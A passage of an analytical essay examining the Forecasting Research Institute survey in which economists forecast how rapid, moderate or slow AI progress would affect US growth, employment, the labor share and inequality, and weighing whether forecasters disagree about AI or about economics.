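Each respondent then gave what they expected after weighing all the ways AI might develop (an unconditional forecast) and what they would expect if one of the three descriptions came true (a conditional forecast). These are the economists' median answers, with GDP and TFP growth averaged over the five years before each date.

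| | Recent value | 2030, unconditional | 2030, if rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth a year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
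| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Economists expected growth of 2.0 percent through 2030 if progress is slow and 2.6 percent if it is moderate. Weighting the three conditional forecasts by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

Medians don't always combine neatly, but here the median growth forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, add up to the unconditional forecast. That forecast is so ordinary because most economists are cautious about growth even when they assume extremely capable AI. If they raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and lowered the other two in proportion, their growth forecast would rise only to 2.8 percent.

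The 2.5 percent is still higher than most forecasts. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the late 2020s are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the two for the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Faster AI progress explains only part of the difference, because the economists expected 2.0 percent in the late 2040s even if AI progress was slow.

Growth of 3.5 percent would be a large change too. By 2050 the economy would be 25 percent larger than under the unconditional forecast. Output per hour would grow 4 percent a year, about twice as fast as now, though the shrinking workforce would offset some of that gain. But 3.5 percent is far below the growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation or in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Even Moll and Imas use a higher baseline of 4 to 5 percent.

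The economists mostly explained their caution by how long earlier technologies took to spread, but they also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect by 2030. It is a weaker reason for 2050, which in the rapid scenario is two decades after AI surpasses people at most tasks. The same economists expected people to use generative AI in 62 percent of working hours by then if progress is rapid, so they must expect modest gains from each use or bottlenecks elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti's weak links could produce such a result, since AI surpasses people at only "most" tasks in the rapid scenario, and there may be some it cannot do.

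The median AI expert expected 3.7 percent growth through 2030 if progress is rapid, and 5.3 percent in the late 2040s. Some forecasts were far higher. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who took part as a superforecaster, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and reports in *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* being shocked by the extent of the disagreement.

### Jobs and wealth

If AI progress is rapid, economists expect many people to leave the workforce, but few of them to be counted as unemployed. They forecast that labor force participation will fall to 55.0 percent by 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 59.2 percent if it is slow. Among about 270 million adults, that difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. The rest of the decline would happen even with slow progress, largely because the population is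 aging.

Economists also expect the losses in different places than most models of the next few years, in which AI replaces cognitive work first. In the economists' rapid-scenario forecast for 2050, office and professional industries keep about a fifth of the workforce, as today, while the share in construction, manufacturing and mining falls from 13 to 8 percent. The occupations that economists expected to grow by 2030 also had no clear relation to the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Acemoglu used.

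The richest tenth of households last held 80 percent of US wealth in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Median household income still rises in the rapid forecast, to 24 percent above its 2023 level, but the economists' growth forecasts would make the economy about 2.3 times as large by 2050. The fall in the labor share explains only a small part of that gap. Either inequality among households would have to rise hugely to explain the rest, or many respondents extended each historical series separately without checking whether the results fit together. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have relied too much on past data, which the survey displayed prominently next to each question.

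Economists prefer policies that suit an economy in which most displaced workers can find other work. Retraining was supported by 71.8 percent of economists, and a federal job guarantee by 13.7 percent, compared with 57.1 percent of the public. Some economists doubted that the preferred policies could keep up if AI progressed rapidly.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected published growth forecasts and concluded that the disagreement was "about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists and people in the AI industry would make similar growth forecasts if they expected AI to have the same capabilities.

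Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance in the economists' forecasts. For GDP growth to 2030, about 84 percent of the variance comes from uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. Another 16.1 percent arises because economists expect different growth from the same level of AI progress, and only 0.3 percent because they give different odds of rapid progress.

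That last figure is small partly because these economists expect rapid progress to change growth very little. Its size depends on how much the odds vary and on the square of the growth difference between rapid progress and the other two cases. The published figures imply a difference of about one percentage point. If it were ten points and nothing else changed, the odds would become the larger source of disagreement. The calculation therefore applies to people who expect modest effects from AI, and it can't show what separates them from people who expect 30 percent growth.

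The conditional forecasts are better evidence against Cunningham. Economists told to assume AI that outperforms every freelance engineer and manages companies like a highly competent chief executive still expected growth of 3.5 percent. Unless they discounted that assumption, they must disagree with the AI industry partly about economics.

The survey's wording allows for such discounting. Each description combines cognitive skills with robotics, and respondents who departed from the rapid description usually assumed faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics. The rapid description also has no upper limit, so one person may have imagined AI that barely meets it while another imagined AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think the effect was small.

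The dates also make the forecasts harder to interpret. The descriptions apply to the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers 2025 through 2029, before the AI they describe has fully arrived. If growth were 2.4 percent in each of the first two years, it would have to average 3.9 percent over the other three for the five-year average to reach 3.3 percent. The forecasts for 2050 have the opposite problem, because the descriptions don't specify how AI develops after 2030. Two economists whose forecasts differ because they expect different AI capabilities in 2045 would appear to disagree about economics.

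### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3 percent) completed the survey. They dropped 26 who did not meet their criteria. Of the 69 economists, 24 worked on AI, 43 worked on growth and technology, and only two came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the 69 "leading economists", but 63 percent had never published in one of the field's top five journals. They were also younger and more often European than the economists invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference, but weighting cannot correct for whatever made these economists willing to spend eight hours forecasting the effects of AI.

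Researchers can measure public opinion much more precisely than economists' opinions. An August 2026 survey about AI questioned 10,980 US adults, enough to bring the random error on a percentage below one point, compared with about 12 points for a random sample of 69. But the public's answers don't show what economists expect, so a more precise estimate of economists' views would still require surveying more economists.

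### Whether expectations have changed

No one asked a comparable group of economists the same questions before 2022. The University of Chicago's Clark Center has asked a panel of leading economists about AI and growth, but only whether they agree with general statements. Earlier surveys of AI researchers asked mainly when machines would outperform people. Karger's results therefore show what some economists expected in early 2026, but not how much their expectations had changed.

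Cunningham's collection offers a rough substitute, because it lists 14 published estimates by date. Two of them, from Korinek and Suh and from *GATE*, come from models with full automation. Among the other 12, the highest estimates are older. Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated in May 2023 that AI could add 2.8 percentage points to annual growth, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimated 2.5 points in May 2024. None of the seven published between June 2024 and September 2025 exceeds 1.3 points. Korinek co-wrote both the 2023 estimate and the 2024 AGI scenarios, so the range of one economist's published estimates can widen without a new forecast replacing an earlier one.

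The list is a poor measure of a trend because the forecasts come from different authors, some cover only Europe, and the figures mix TFP with GDP. The forecasts are also not all independent, since the BIS took its assumed productivity boost partly from Baily's group and Goldman Sachs, and the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model reused some of Acemoglu's inputs. Still, the conventional forecasts listed show no sign of having risen as language models improved.

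Commentators often treat results from the AGI models as forecasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of forecasts from 0.1 to 30 percent extra growth a year, a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. In Cunningham's table, the 30 percent figure comes from *GATE*. But Cunningham also quotes *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying he does not personally predict that US growth will average 30 percent over the next ten years.

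In February 2026, another expert panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, answered a shorter version of Karger's survey. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the 10 percent in Karger's sample. Yet the growth forecast for 2030 was again 2.5 percent, and the forecast if progress is rapid was slightly lower than in Karger's survey, at 3.0 percent. The forecasts for 2050 were each half a point higher. The two panels contained different people, so the results don't prove that anyone changed their mind, but they fit the earlier calculation, in which much higher odds of rapid progress barely raise expected growth.

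*Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the beliefs of the panel's economists and computer scientists. In February, however, their answers differed at least on growth. The median computer scientist expected growth of 5.0 percent a year through 2030 if AI progress is rapid, two percentage points more than the median economist.

Argument alone seems to change few minds. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts explained their forecasts to one another. They estimated the probability that world output would grow more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The superforecasters' median fell from 5 to 2.5 percent during the tournament, and the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the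 other side's case, and their forecasts did not converge either.

The essay argues that people fall back on their existing beliefs about how the world changes because the arguments are weak. Models such as Jones and Tonetti's produce either ordinary or explosive growth depending on their assumptions. This explanation is plausible, but the tournament took place before ChatGPT and tested whether arguments changed people's minds. People may respond more to data, once there is enough to show which forecasts are more accurate.

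So far in 2026, most forecasters have kept to familiar numbers. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that in another survey by the institute that spring, about 80 percent of economists expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026, as did similar shares of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists polled at the end of November expected continued growth and no recession soon. They named a collapse in AI spending as the probable cause of the next recession.
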